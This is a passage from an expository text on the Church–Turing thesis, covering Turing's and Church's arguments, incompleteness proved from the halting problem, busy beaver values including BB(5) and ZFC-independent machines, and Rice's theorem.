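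Turing did this in the ninth section of his 1936 paper. He asked which processes a person can carry out in computing a number, and he proposed the following limits:

- The calculator writes symbols in squares, and these squares may as well lie in a single row.
- There are only finitely many different symbols.
- The calculator can see at most a fixed number of squares, B, at one time.
- There are only finitely many states of mind that matter to the calculation.
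- A simple step changes at most one symbol, and only in a square that the calculator can see.
- In a simple step, the calculator can look at new squares only if they are within a fixed distance, L, of squares already in view.
- The present state of mind and the visible symbols determine the next step and the next state of mind.

He gave reasons for most of these. If there were infinitely many symbols, he argued, some would differ so little that the calculator could not tell them apart. In a footnote, he made this precise by treating a symbol as a region of ink in a unit square and measuring the difference between two symbols by how much ink must be moved, and how far, to turn one into the other. Among infinitely many such symbols, some must be arbitrarily close together. A calculator can still use long strings of symbols, but cannot take them in at a glance. Turing's example was that nobody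 can see immediately whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number.

Turing considered whether a person calculating could jump straight to a distant square that has a special mark. He argued that single symbols can mark only a limited number of squares this way, and that any further squares must be marked with strings of symbols, which take many simple steps to recognize. For example, if a very long paper refers to "Theorem 157767733443477", the reader has to find the theorem by comparing numbers digit by digit, perhaps ticking the digits off in pencil.

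A machine can do the calculator's work if it has one state for each state of mind, scans B squares at a time and moves up to L squares in one step. An ordinary Turing machine can imitate this one by visiting the B squares in turn and using its state to record what it has scanned. If the calculator sees five squares, each blank or containing one of ten digits, there are 11⁵ = 161,051 possible views. The ordinary machine therefore needs many states, but only finitely many.

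Turing's restriction to a single row of squares is perhaps the least secure part of his argument. Gandy complained that Turing had argued it "much too briefly", because squares that are neighbours on a sheet of paper may be far apart on a tape. For ordinary sheets of paper, one can solve this by listing the squares on the tape with their row, column and symbol, and having the machine search the list whenever a human calculator would look up or down. Dershowitz and Gurevich question more generally whether a string of symbols can encode every structure that a calculator might use.

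Another doubt is that there is no obvious reason why human states of mind should resemble the settings of a machine. Turing answered this with a version of his argument that does not mention states of mind. A person doing a calculation can always stop, forget everything and come back later, provided that there is a note explaining how to continue. If the person does only one step at each sitting, each note must contain enough instructions to carry out one step and write the next note. The tape and the current note together form a single string of symbols, and each such string determines the next. Turing assumed that logic can express the rule leading from one string to the next, and concluded that a machine can write out the whole series.

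The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a second answer, which does not require notes. If there are a hundred relevant states of mind and 161,051 possible views, the calculator can be in 16,105,100 situations. A table with one line for each would describe everything the calculator does, however rich or mysterious the states of mind are. The argument depends on there being finitely many states of mind, each of which always leads to the same action in the same circumstances. Turing therefore did not need to assume that the mind is a machine.

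### Church's step-by-step argument

Church also argued directly that every calculable function is recursive. He supposed that an algorithm for a function F calculates F(n) by producing a series of expressions, each effectively calculable from the earlier ones, and that one can tell when the series is complete and what the answer is. He coded the expressions as numbers and considered the function that gives the next expression from n and the series so far. If this function and the one that extracts the answer are both recursive, then F is recursive, because the only other operation is a search for the end of the series.

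Church made a similar argument about proofs. A function F is calculable within a logic if, whenever F(m) = n, the logic proves the equation that expresses this. Anyone can then find a value of F by searching through the proofs. If each rule of the logic is a recursive operation and the list of axioms is recursive, then F is recursive.

In both arguments Church had to show that the individual steps are recursive, but he had assumed only that they are effectively calculable. He closed the gap by saying that he would "interpret" the requirement of effective calculability to mean that the steps are recursive. In a footnote he added that without some such interpretation it is hard to see how the notion of an algorithm could have any exact meaning. Sieg called this move the "stumbling block" of the argument and described the reasoning as semi-circular. The Stanford Encyclopedia considers that verdict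 too harsh but agrees that Church did not adequately support the step.

Church showed that a calculation made up entirely of recursive steps always gives a recursive function, so if some calculable function is not recursive, at least one step in its calculation is not recursive. Turing supplied the missing part of the argument by giving reasons why each step must be as simple as changing one visible symbol.

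Turing's own argument about proofs avoids Church's difficulty because it concerns one particular logic, Hilbert and Ackermann's first-order logic, rather than logics in general. Turing explained how a machine can list all the provable formulas of this logic. Suppose an axiom defines a sequence, meaning that for every n one can prove from it either "the nth digit is 1" or "the nth digit is 0". The machine lists provable formulas until one of the two appears, prints the digit and moves on to the next. Every sequence that one can calculate by proof in this logic is therefore computable. The converse also holds, because formulas of this logic can describe the machines.

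This kind of reasoning also explains why a stronger formal system does not calculate more functions, which Gödel found remarkable. A machine can search through the stronger system's proofs too. Provability, by contrast, depends on the system, since a stronger one usually proves more sentences. In 1946 Gödel said that Turing's concept had given logicians their first absolute definition of an interesting notion about knowledge, meaning one that does not depend on the formalism.

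### Why Gödel changed his mind

Gödel rejected Church's proposal in 1934 and was unsure of his own definition. He accepted the thesis only after seeing Turing's version. All the definitions give the same functions, so Turing's mathematics cannot have been the reason. Gödel had suggested to Church starting from the generally accepted properties of calculation, and Turing's analysis comes close to doing this. Course notes from Harvey Mudd College quote a 1951 lecture in which Gödel said that the most satisfactory approach is to reduce finite procedures to "a machine with a finite number of parts". He could then define a formal system as any mechanical procedure for producing formulas, a definition he had lacked in 1931.

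Church reached a similar judgement in his 1937 review of Turing's paper. He wrote that Turing's definition makes the identification with effectiveness "evident immediately", whereas recursive functions and λ-terms require preliminary theorems. But he thought the other two were easier to build into a system of logic.

In 1972 Gödel objected that Turing had completely disregarded the fact that the mind "is not static, but constantly developing". He thought that even if a person has only finitely many distinguishable states of mind at each stage, the number might grow without limit as the person develops.

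This objection does not seem to damage the thesis, because someone who acquires new concepts while working and uses them to decide what to do next is no longer following an effective method. Gödel's remark is relevant to the separate question of whether people can do more mathematics than any rule allows.

### Can anyone prove the thesis?

Kleene held that nobody can prove the thesis, because "effectively calculable" is a vague, intuitive notion and "computable" is an exact one. This reason is insufficient. The American logician Elliott Mendelson pointed out in 1990 that the converse of the thesis involves the same vague notion, yet everyone accepts the simple argument for it as a proof.

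Saul Kripke, an American philosopher and logician, argued in 2013 that the Church–Turing thesis follows from Gödel's completeness theorem. He regards a calculation as a kind of deduction. For example, if the instructions are to put 2 in a box and then add 3 to whatever the box contains, it follows logically that the box then contains 5. Kripke also assumes that first-order logic can express the steps of any mathematical argument, a claim that some logicians call Hilbert's thesis. By the completeness theorem, each result of the calculation then has a first-order proof from the instructions. A Turing machine can find every such proof, so it can find every result.

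Each step after the assumption is a theorem. But Hilbert's thesis connects the informal notion of a mathematical argument with a formal one, much as the Church–Turing thesis does for the informal notion of calculation. (The name is misleading, because Hilbert considered second-order logic indispensable.) Kripke's argument is still valuable to anyone who finds it easier to accept that first-order logic can express every calculation than that a Turing machine can carry out every calculation.

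In a 2008 paper, Dershowitz and Gurevich stated axioms for calculation, an approach Gödel had once suggested. Three of the axioms describe a calculation as a process that goes from one definite state to the next by fixed rules. A fourth allows only undeniably computable operations at the start. From these they proved that every numerical function calculated in this way is partial recursive, and they called the result a proof of Church's thesis. One objection, made in the Stanford Encyclopedia, is that their theorem does not mention effective calculability. Church's thesis follows from the theorem only if the axioms describe everything a person could do by following rules, which is another unproved thesis of much the same kind.

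Turing wrote in 1936 that all arguments for his claim that his machines can compute every number naturally regarded as computable are bound to be "fundamentally, appeals to intuition", and therefore rather unsatisfactory mathematically. In 1954 he discussed a closely related thesis, that every systematic method has a corresponding puzzle of a certain exactly defined type, and wrote that "propaganda is more appropriate to it than proof" because its status is "something between a theorem and a definition". In a manuscript he compared "systematic method" to "vegetable", a word people understand well enough until somebody asks about rhubarb and tomatoes.

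Church had offered his identification of effective calculability with recursiveness as a definition, but Post called it a "working hypothesis". Post warned that presenting it as a definition hides a fundamental discovery about the limits of human mathematical powers and "blinds us to the need of its continual verification". He hoped to turn the hypothesis into a natural law by devising wider and wider formulations of what a person can do and reducing each to his model of a worker and boxes. Church replied in a review of Post's paper that effectiveness in the ordinary sense has no exact definition, so the hypothesis has no exact meaning either. He argued that defining effectiveness as computability by an arbitrary machine, subject to restrictions of finiteness, removes the need for a hypothesis.

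Church was free to define "effective" as he did, but Post's point still holds, because somebody may yet describe a routine that people can follow and that no Turing machine can carry out. The Hungarian logician László Kalmár came nearest to proposing one in 1959. For a problem like the halting problem, he suggested running the program while looking for a proof, by any correct means, that it never stops. This is not an effective method, because "any correct means" is not a finite set of instructions. Turing's analysis leads to a theorem that if human calculators have the limits he listed, every function they can calculate by rule is computable. Mathematics alone cannot prove that people following rules have these limits, but the claim is very plausible and nobody has found a counterexample.

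### Could a machine do more than a person?

Church's review defined Turing's concept differently from Turing. It called a sequence computable if one can devise a machine that prints it, "occupying a finite space and with working parts of finite size". Under this definition, a human calculator is one kind of Turing machine. Turing had started with the human calculator, and the limits he placed on its sight and memory do not obviously apply to machines. A machine might, for example, change millions of symbols at once.

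In 1980 Gandy separated the claim about what people can calculate from the claim that a Turing machine can calculate whatever any machine can. He called the second claim Thesis M. Many authors have treated the agreement between definitions as evidence for Thesis M too. Allen Newell, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, wrote that year that all attempts to formulate general notions of mechanism lead to the same class of functions. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls this inference a fallacy, because the definitions that agree describe what people can do by effective methods.

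Gandy tried to support Thesis M with an argument like Turing's, but only for discrete machines, which go from one distinct state to the next. He assumed a lower limit on the size of a machine's parts, an upper limit on the speed of signals, and a limit on the number of different types of basic part. He also assumed that what happens to any part depends only on its immediate surroundings. From exact versions of these assumptions, he proved that a Turing machine can calculate the behaviour of every such machine, including those with many parts working in parallel.

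One example that satisfies his conditions, according to Szabo in *Human and Machine Computation*, is the Game of Life, invented by the British mathematician John Conway. It is a grid of cells, each alive or dead, that all change at once depending on their neighbours. A Turing machine cannot change all the cells at once, but it can keep a copy of the old grid and work out the new one cell by cell. Working in parallel saves time but does not increase the range of functions that can be computed.

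Gandy knew that Thesis M fails without physical limits. In Newton's mechanics, he noted, rigid rods may have any length and messengers may travel at any speed. A simple illustration of what unlimited speed allows is the accelerating Turing machine, which takes one second over its first move, half a second over the next, a quarter over the one after that, and so on. Since 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2, it completes infinitely many moves in two seconds. It can solve the halting problem for ordinary machines as follows:

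1. Write 0 on a square reserved for the answer.
2. Simulate the given machine, one move at a time.
3. If the simulated machine stops, go back and change the 0 to 1.

The answer square changes at most once, so after two seconds it contains 1 if the given machine stops and 0 if it runs forever. This does not conflict with the proof that the halting problem is undecidable. A program that runs an accelerating machine and then does the opposite of its result is not an ordinary program, so the machine's results for ordinary programs need not apply to it.

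The accelerating machine shows that Thesis M is not a truth of logic, but it does not show that anyone could build a machine that violates it. If the squares are a millimetre wide, the accelerating machine has to move faster than light by its fortieth move.

Some physicists and logicians have tried to get the same effect within the known laws of physics. In general relativity, time can pass at very different rates in different places. Hajnal Andréka, István Németi and Péter Németi describe a computer that has unlimited time to run a program while only a finite time passes for the person waiting for the result. The computer sends a signal if the program stops, so if no signal has arrived by a certain moment, the person knows that the program never stops. The three maintain that the device is consistent with accepted scientific principles and that people might eventually build it. The computer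 would still need an unlimited supply of tape and have to work forever. Gandy's conditions do not cover it, so his theorem does not rule it out.

Endless tosses of a fair coin would almost certainly produce a sequence that no Turing machine prints, because the computable sequences can be listed and the probability of producing one of them is therefore zero. But nobody can choose the sequence beforehand, so the tosses do not help calculate the values of a given function, such as the one that answers the halting problem.

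### Quantum computers and efficiency

Quantum computers are real, and many people assume that they can solve problems that are impossible for ordinary computers. However, they compute no new functions. The state of a quantum computer with n basic units, called qubits, corresponds to a list of 2ⁿ numbers called amplitudes. Each step of a program changes the list by fixed rules of arithmetic. With one qubit, for example, the list has two amplitudes, a and b, and one common operation changes them like this:

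```
(a, b)   becomes   ((a + b)/√2, (a − b)/√2)

(1, 0)   →   (1/√2, 1/√2)   →   (1, 0)
```

The probability of each result is the square of its amplitude's size. After one operation the two results are equally likely, and after two the first result is certain. A person could calculate this on paper. In general, if the numbers in the rules are computable, a Turing machine can work out all the amplitudes as accurately as necessary and add up the probability of each possible answer. A quantum program for a function must give the right answer with a probability clearly above one half, so the Turing machine can identify that answer.

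The difficulty is the length of the list, which contains more than 10¹⁵ numbers for 50 qubits and doubles with every further qubit. Quantum computers therefore challenge a different claim, usually called the extended Church–Turing thesis. In the version that Andrew Yao stated in 2003, if some device computes a function in T steps, a Turing machine can compute it in at most Tᵏ steps, where k is a fixed number that depends only on the problem. If k is 3, a computation that takes the device a thousand steps takes the Turing machine at most a billion. Other versions allow the Turing machine to toss coins. If the claim is true, an ordinary computer can compute whatever any other device can, with at most a slowdown of this kind.

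In 1994 the American mathematician Peter Shor found a quantum method for factoring whole numbers that stays within such a limit on the number of steps. Every method then known for ordinary computers took far longer on large numbers. This is evidence against the extended thesis but does not refute it, because nobody has proved that ordinary computers need so long. Nobody has ruled out that P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. If P = NP, the extended thesis is trivially true, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia.

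The extended thesis also differs from the 1936 thesis because its truth depends on the laws of physics. In 1985 David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, and Stephen Wolfram independently proposed that a universal machine can simulate every finite physical system, and the truth of this thesis depends on physics too. Deutsch pointed out that a Turing machine cannot do this perfectly, because quantities in classical physics vary continuously and a Turing machine works with separate symbols. The thesis is therefore usually about simulation to any chosen accuracy.

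Nobody knows whether the thesis is true in this form. Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed in 1981 that waves obeying the standard wave equation can begin in a computable state and later behave in a way that no Turing machine can calculate, but such a starting state may not be physically possible. A physical process that no Turing machine could simulate would refute this thesis, but it would refute the Church–Turing thesis only if a person with pencil and paper could obtain the same results by following rules.

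## How does uncomputability explain incompleteness?

Turing's analysis of calculation gave Gödel the exact definition of a formal system that he had lacked in 1931, namely a system whose proofs a Turing machine can check. In August 1963 Gödel added a note to an English translation of his 1931 paper, saying that Turing's work had made a completely general version of both incompleteness theorems possible. In a similar 1964 postscript to his Princeton lectures, quoted in *The Interplay Between Computability and Incomputability* (Soare 2008), he called the definition "precise and unquestionably adequate" and extended both theorems to "every consistent formal system containing a certain amount of finitary number theory".

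Turing's work also leads to a second proof of the first theorem, which starts from the halting problem and shows why adding axioms never removes incompleteness.

### Sets that a program can list

A set is computably enumerable if some program can list all its members, in any order, though it may have to run forever. In a 1944 paper, Post made these sets a subject in their own right. They suited him because, as Soare points out, his normal systems generated strings rather than calculating the values of functions.

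The theorems of a formal system form a computably enumerable set, because a program can search through all proofs and print the last line of each. Conversely, any computably enumerable set of sentences can be turned into the axioms of a formal system, even if no program can decide which sentences belong to the set. The American logician William Craig showed how in 1953. Take a program that lists the set, and replace the nth sentence on the list, A, with A ∧ A ∧ … ∧ A, where A appears n times. To check whether a string is an axiom, a program counts the copies, generates the list as far as the nth sentence, and checks that this sentence is A.

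The programs that stop are another example, because one can run all programs side by side and print each one when it stops. But Cooper (2013) explains in *Incomputability After Alan Turing* that no program can recognise all those that never stop, because a calculation still running might finish later.

Post proved that a set is decidable exactly when it and its complement are both computably enumerable. To decide whether an item is in the set, one lists both and waits for the item to appear. Since the halting problem is undecidable, the programs that never stop are not computably enumerable. So no machine can list all the truths of the form "this program never stops", whereas a machine can list the theorems of any formal system.

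### The proof from the halting problem

Let F be a formal system that contains Robinson arithmetic. For each program p, let Stops(p) be the arithmetical sentence "some number codes a complete run of p on its own text". Suppose that F is sound, meaning that it proves only true sentences, and that it proves or refutes Stops(p) for every p. Then this program would solve the halting problem:

```
given p, for n = 1, 2, 3, …
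   run p on its own text for n steps
        if it has stopped, answer "stops"
   check the nth string of signs
        if it is a proof in F of ¬Stops(p), answer "never stops"
```

If p stops, the first test eventually detects this. If p never stops, Stops(p) is false, so F does not prove it and must prove its negation, which the second test finds. But no program solves the halting problem, so for at least one program p, F proves neither Stops(p) nor ¬Stops(p). There must be infinitely many such programs. If there were only finitely many, adding the true answers as axioms would give a sound formal system that settles every case, which the same argument rules out.

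Dowek calls this the computer scientist's proof and recommends it for a first course. He assumes, as above, that F is true of the ordinary whole numbers, but the argument works with weaker assumptions. Whenever p stops, F can prove Stops(p) by checking the run step by step. So if F is consistent and proves ¬Stops(p), then p never stops. Consistency is therefore enough to show that F fails to prove some true statement of the form ¬Stops(p). F might still wrongly prove Stops(p) for the same program. A further assumption, Gödel's ω-consistency, rules this out, because F can prove of each particular number that it does not code a complete run of p.

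One can find a program that F cannot settle, although the proof does not seem to identify it. Let q be a program that, given p, searches for a proof in F of ¬Stops(p) and stops if it finds one. Run q on its own text. If q stopped, it would have found a proof in F of ¬Stops(q), but F could also prove Stops(q) by following the run. So if F is consistent, q never stops, and F cannot prove that it never stops. bbchallenge's *Advanced topics on Busy Beavers* describes a similar machine, which searches for a proof that it will itself run forever.

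The sentence ¬Stops(q) is true exactly if F does not prove it, so it is a Gödel sentence about a program. The same construction works for any computably enumerable set of programs that never stop, whether or not a formal system produced it. Given a program that lists the set, one can construct a non-stopping program that the set omits. Post called sets like the set of stopping programs "creative" because any computable list of their non-members can be extended.

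Gödel's own proof came first and needs no general theory of programs, only a coding of formulas and proofs. Because it derives a contradiction from one explicit sentence by simple steps, the argument can be carried out within F, which leads directly to the second incompleteness theorem. The proof from halting uses a diagonal argument only once, to show that the halting problem is unsolvable, and then applies to all formal systems together. It makes clear that the particular axioms do not matter, even if new ones are added, as long as a machine can list them all.

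### Two sets that no program can separate

By changing Gödel's sentence, Rosser showed that consistency alone is enough for the full theorem. Replacing the halting problem with a slightly different one gives the same result, as in an argument Kleene published in 1950.

Let Z be the set of programs that, when run on their own text, stop and answer 0. Let O be the set of those that stop and answer 1. Both are computably enumerable, and they have no members in common. Suppose that a program called sep separates them. It always stops, answers 1 for every program in Z and 0 for every program in O, and may give either answer for any other program. Consider what sep answers when its input is its own text:

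| Answer of sep about itself | Set that sep therefore belongs to | Answer it should have given |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Z | 1 |
| 1 | O | 0 |

Both answers are wrong, so no such program exists. This result is stronger than the unsolvability of the halting problem, because sep could give either answer for programs that never stop.

Let Zero(p) be the sentence that p, run on its own text, answers 0. If p is in Z, F proves Zero(p). If p is in O, F proves ¬Zero(p), because F can prove that p's actual answer is its only one. Dowek notes that this last fact, unlike the earlier argument, does not require F to be sound or even consistent. Its proof uses Rosser's trick again. F compares any other supposed run with the actual one and has to rule out only the finitely many numbers below a certain limit.

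Now let s be the program that, given p, searches for a proof in F of either Zero(p) or ¬Zero(p). It answers 1 if it finds the first and 0 if it finds the second. If F were consistent and complete, s would always stop and would separate Z from O, which is impossible. So every consistent formal system that contains Robinson arithmetic is incomplete.

We again get an independent sentence by running s on its own text. If s outputs 1, it has found a proof of Zero(s), but F also proves ¬Zero(s) because the output is 1. If s outputs 0, it has found a proof of ¬Zero(s), but F also proves Zero(s). So if F is consistent, s finds neither proof, and Zero(s) is independent of F.

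### Turing's attempt to go beyond incompleteness

After his 1936 paper, Turing went to Princeton to study under Church. His thesis, published in 1939, examined an obvious response to the second incompleteness theorem. If a theory cannot prove its own consistency, one can add the statement that it is consistent as an axiom. Let F₀ be arithmetic with induction, F₁ be F₀ with the axiom Con(F₀), F₂ be F₁ with the axiom Con(F₁), and so on.

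Adding any finite number of consistency statements does not make the theory complete, and neither does adding all of them. A program can list the axioms of F₀, F₁, F₂ and so on, so their union, F_ω, is also a formal system and cannot prove its own consistency. Adding Con(F_ω) gives F_ω₊₁, and the process can continue from there. Cantor had introduced ordinal numbers, such as ω and ω + 1, to count beyond an infinite series. Turing called the families of theories built this way ordinal logics.

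Turing obtained a remarkable result. Every true sentence of the form "p never stops" has a proof at level ω + 1, provided that one describes level ω in a suitable way. To construct the description for a given program p, one writes a program u that lists axioms in stages. (In this part of the argument, p needs no input.) It works like this:

```
stage n:   run p for n steps
           if p has not stopped, list the axioms of Fₙ
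           if p has stopped, list the sentence "the theory that u lists is consistent"
```

Let U be the theory that u lists. If p never stops, U is exactly F_ω. Adding the axiom Con(U) gives a theory that can reason as follows:

1. Suppose that p stops.
2. Then Con(U) is one of U's axioms, so U proves its own consistency.
3. By the second incompleteness theorem, U is inconsistent.
4. This contradicts the axiom Con(U), so p never stops.

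Step 3 is possible because arithmetic with induction can prove the second theorem. The reasoning seems to prove that any program never stops, including programs that do stop. But if p stops, U is inconsistent and the axiom Con(U) is false. To trust the proof, one must already know that p never stops, because otherwise U is not the real F_ω.

The method therefore fails as a way of discovering truths. Two descriptions of the same level can yield different theorems, and no program can pick out all the correct descriptions. If a program can list the correct descriptions used, the resulting theories together form a single sound formal system, which is again incomplete. Solomon Feferman, an American logician, showed in 1962 that adding stronger principles than consistency makes it possible to reach every truth of arithmetic, but the right descriptions must still be chosen. Turing saw the limitation,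 and Cooper quotes Turing's remark that he had eliminated "not intuition but ingenuity".

### Oracle machines

In about a page of the same thesis, Turing described a machine that can consult an oracle. The oracle is "some unspecified means" of solving problems of the form "for every n there is a k such that …", and the machine can use it as one of its basic operations. Turing added that the oracle itself cannot be a machine. He wanted to find problems harder than any of that form.

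In Soare's version, the machine has a second tape that it can read but not change. For a halting oracle, square n of this tape contains 1 if program n halts and 0 if it does not. The tape contains infinitely many answers, but a run that halts reads only finitely many of them. Logicians say that one set is computable relative to another if a machine can decide the first with the second on its oracle tape. Post developed this into a way of comparing unsolvable problems, and Soare regards it as the central concept of the subject.

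Oracles also show that incompleteness extends beyond formal systems. Suppose we add to arithmetic every true sentence of the form "p never stops". The new theory is sound and settles every halting question. It is not a formal system, because no ordinary program can recognise its axioms, but a program with a halting oracle can. Such programs have a halting problem of their own, which none of them can solve. If the theory settled every case of that problem, a program with the oracle could solve it by searching for proofs, as before. The theory is therefore incomplete.

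### Busy beavers

The mathematician Tibor Radó published a simple example of an uncomputable function in 1962. It concerns Turing machines with n states and two symbols, 0 and 1, that start on a tape full of 0s. At each step the machine prints a symbol, moves one square left or right, and either enters a new state or stops. His function S(n) is the largest number of steps taken by any of these machines that eventually stops. A machine that takes S(n) steps is called a busy beaver, and many authors write BB(n) for S(n).

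With two states, each of the four entries in a table has nine options, which gives 6,561 machines. This one takes the most steps:

| State | Scans 0 | Scans 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | print 1, move right, go to B | print 1, move left, go to B |
| B | print 1, move left, go to A | print 1, move right, stop |

```
start     A       0  0 [0] 0
step 1    B       0  0  1 [0]
step 2    A       0  0 [1] 1
step 3    B       0 [0] 1  1
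step 4    A      [0] 1  1  1
step 5    B       1 [1] 1  1
step 6    stop    1  1 [1] 1
```

So S(2) = 6. If a program could calculate S(n) for every n, it could also solve the halting problem. To find out whether a machine with n states ever stops, it would run the machine for S(n) steps. A machine still running after that would never stop. Any number larger than S(n) would work too, so no computable function is an upper bound for S. Ackermann's function, for example, is computable, so S exceeds it infinitely often.

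A sound formal system F can prove only finitely many values of S. If F proved infinitely many, a program could compute an upper bound for S(m) by searching F's proofs until one ends in "S(n) = k" for some n ≥ m. Since S increases with n, S(m) would be at most k, but S has no computable upper bound.

### The fifth and sixth values

The first four values of S are 1, 6, 21 and 107. Radó wrote in 1963 that the case of four states seemed "entirely hopeless at present", but Allen Brady published a proof in 1983. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a machine with five states that stops after 47,176,870 steps. Brady predicted the next year that nobody would ever prove that this is the maximum.

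In 2022 Tristan Stérin set up a website, bbchallenge.org, to organise work on the problem, and hundreds of people took part. A contributor known only as mxdys wrote the proof for Coq, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. bbchallenge's *BB(5) = 47,176,870* announced the result in July 2024 and reported that Coq takes about ten hours to check the proof on an ordinary laptop.

*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) explains the proof. There are 16,679,880,978,201 machines with five states, but most duplicate others or differ only in parts that are never used, which leaves 181,385,789 to examine. The machines that stop were easy, because a computer can run them for 47 million steps. The difficulty was proving that each of the others never stops. The usual method is to describe a set of situations that includes the starting one, includes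 none in which the machine stops, and has no move leading out of it. For a machine that replaces every 0 with a 1 and moves right without changing state, "scanning a 0 with only 0s to the right" describes such a set.

Programs that search for these descriptions dealt with all but 13 machines, which needed individual proofs. One of the 13 falls into a repeating pattern only after more than 5 × 10⁵¹ steps. The Coq proof for another is almost 7,000 lines long.

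Nobody knows S(6). Quanta Magazine (2025) reports that mxdys raised the lower bound twice in June 2025, nine days apart. The bounds are written in a notation where 10↑↑3 means a tower of three 10s, or 10 to the power 10¹⁰. The 2022 record was above 10↑↑15. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, the first new machine takes more than 10↑↑11,010,000 steps and the second more than 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8.1. The last number is read from the right. A tower of about eight 10s gives the height of a second tower, which gives the height of a third.

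By 30 October 2026, 1,303 machines with six states remained undecided. One of them, Antihydra, in effect calculates this sequence, in which each number is one and a half times the previous one, rounded down:

```
8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135, 202, 303, …
```

The machine stops if, at any point, there have been more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. If odd and even numbers turn up about equally often, as they seem to, it will almost certainly never stop, but nobody knows how to prove this. Determining S(6) requires settling whether it stops.

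Larger machines can encode famous problems. A 25-state machine stops if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, so anyone who knew S(25) could in principle settle the conjecture by running the machine for S(25) steps. In *Three announcements* (2016), Aaronson reported that he, Yuri Matiyasevich and Stefan O'Rear had a 744-state machine that stops if and only if the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers, is false.

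### A machine that set theory cannot settle

ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, is a formal system, so a machine can list its theorems and stop if it finds a contradiction. If ZFC is consistent, the machine never stops, but by the second incompleteness theorem ZFC cannot prove that the machine never stops. If ZFC is also sound, it does not prove that the machine stops either.

If the machine has n states, ZFC cannot prove the value of S(n) if it is consistent. Suppose it proved that S(n) = k. ZFC can also prove that the machine is still running after k steps, by simulating it for that long. Together, these results would prove in ZFC that the machine never stops, and therefore that ZFC is consistent. S(n) is still a definite whole number, and a stronger theory may be able to prove its value.

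Since 2016 people have been building ever smaller machines of this kind. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* gives the history, of which these are the main steps:

| States | Date | Discoverer |
|---|---|---|
| 7,910 | May 2016 | Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson |
| 1,919 | May 2016 | Stefan O'Rear |
| 748 | May 2016 | Stefan O'Rear |
| 745 | July 2023 | Johannes Riebel |
| 636 | August 2024 | Rohan Ridenour |
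| 432 | August 2025 | Andrew J. Wade |
| 335 | 11 October 2026 | Jeff Ketchersid |
| 254 | 13 October 2026 | Mira, with ChatGPT |
| 230 | 19 October 2026 | Elliot Glazer, with ChatGPT |
| 215 | 21 October 2026 | Vladimir Reshetnikov |

The first machine searched for a counterexample to a statement about graphs by the logician Harvey Friedman. He has not published his proof that ZFC cannot settle the statement. O'Rear's machines search for contradictions directly. The last three machines in the table have computer-checked proofs.

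Part of the progress came from better ways of translating programs into Turing machines, and part from replacing ZFC with simpler theories that are inconsistent exactly if ZFC is. Wade left out the axiom of regularity. The theory behind Glazer's machine seems to have just one axiom scheme, a pattern that generates all its axioms, according to theHigherGeometer (2026), who posts about mathematics on the social network Mathstodon.

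theHigherGeometer (2026) reported in November that a smaller machine, with 192 states, stops if and only if New Foundations, a different set theory, is inconsistent. This machine does not count towards the record, because ZFC can prove New Foundations consistent and so can prove that the machine never stops. Ordinary arithmetic with induction cannot prove this, because New Foundations is the stronger theory.

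The smallest n for which ZFC cannot prove the value of S(n) therefore lies between 6 and 215. The lower limit is 6 because the proof of the value of S(5) uses only methods available in ZFC. Aaronson conjectured in 2020 that this n is at most 20, and at most 10 for arithmetic. Every record machine since O'Rear's searches for a contradiction, which takes many states. ZFC may be unable, for some other reason, to prove whether a much smaller machine halts. Nobody has ruled out that this is true of Antihydra, which has six states.

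## What else can no program decide, and what can programs still decide?

Turing proved his undecidability theorem with a diagonal argument, but most later proofs use reduction, which translates a problem already known to be undecidable, such as the halting problem, into the new one. Translating a new problem into the halting problem would not show that the new problem is undecidable, because easy problems can be translated that way too. Cooper remarks that logicians have no good technique besides reduction for showing that natural problems are undecidable. He also reports John Myhill's 1955 result that the known natural examples tended to be the same problem in different notation.

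### Rice's theorem

In 1953 the American logician Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem stating that no program can decide any non-trivial property of what programs compute. Such a property depends only on which inputs lead to a result and what the result is, so two programs that compute the same function either both have it or both lack it. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others do not.

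For the proof, let P be the property and let *never* be a program that runs forever on every input. Suppose that *never* lacks P. Since P is not trivial, some program, *good*, has it. For any program p and input x, one can write this program:

```
h(y):   run p on x and ignore the result
        run good on y and give its result
```

If p stops on x, h computes the same function as *good*, so it has P. If p never stops on x, h never reaches its second line, so it computes the same function as *never* and lacks P. A program that decided P could therefore tell from the text of h whether p stops on x, which no program can do. If *never* has P instead, the proof uses a program that lacks P as *good*, and h then has P exactly when p never stops on x.

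No program can tell, for every program, whether it gives 0 for every input. Given a program p and an input x, we can build a program h that ignores its own input, runs p on x, and then gives 0. This h gives 0 for every input exactly if p stops on x, so a program that could always recognize this property would solve the halting problem. For the same reason, no program can tell, for every pair of programs, whether they compute the same function.

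The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text or of a limited part of its run:

| Question about any given program | Decidable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Does it stop on every input? | no | Rice's theorem |
| Does it have more than 100 lines? | yes | One can count them |
| Does it stop on input 5 within 1,000 steps? | yes | One can run it for 1,000 steps |
| Does it ever use more than 1,000 squares of tape on input 5? | yes | Within 1,000 squares it must eventually stop or repeat a situation |
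| Does it ever carry out its last line on input 5? | no | A separate reduction |

Rice's theorem does not apply to the question of whether a program ever runs its last line, because two programs can compute the same function although only one of them runs its last line. The question is still undecidable, because we can add to any program p a last line that runs exactly when p halts. Deciding whether that line runs would then decide whether p halts.

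A real computer has a fixed amount of memory, so each of its programs must eventually stop or return to an earlier state. In principle, one can therefore decide every question about these programs. Brossard (2026), in *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem*, notes that limits on time and memory make such questions decidable by checking every case, which is the basis of a testing method called bounded model checking. This is practical only when the limits are small, since a single megabyte of memory can be in about 2 to the power 8 million states.

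### Word problems

In 1914 the Norwegian mathematician Axel Thue considered finite lists of pairs of strings, where either string in a pair may replace the other wherever it occurs. He asked whether there is a method for telling if such replacements can turn one given string into another. Algebraists call this the word problem for semigroups. In 1947 Post and Markov independently proved that no such method exists. This was the first problem from mathematics outside logic to be proved undecidable.

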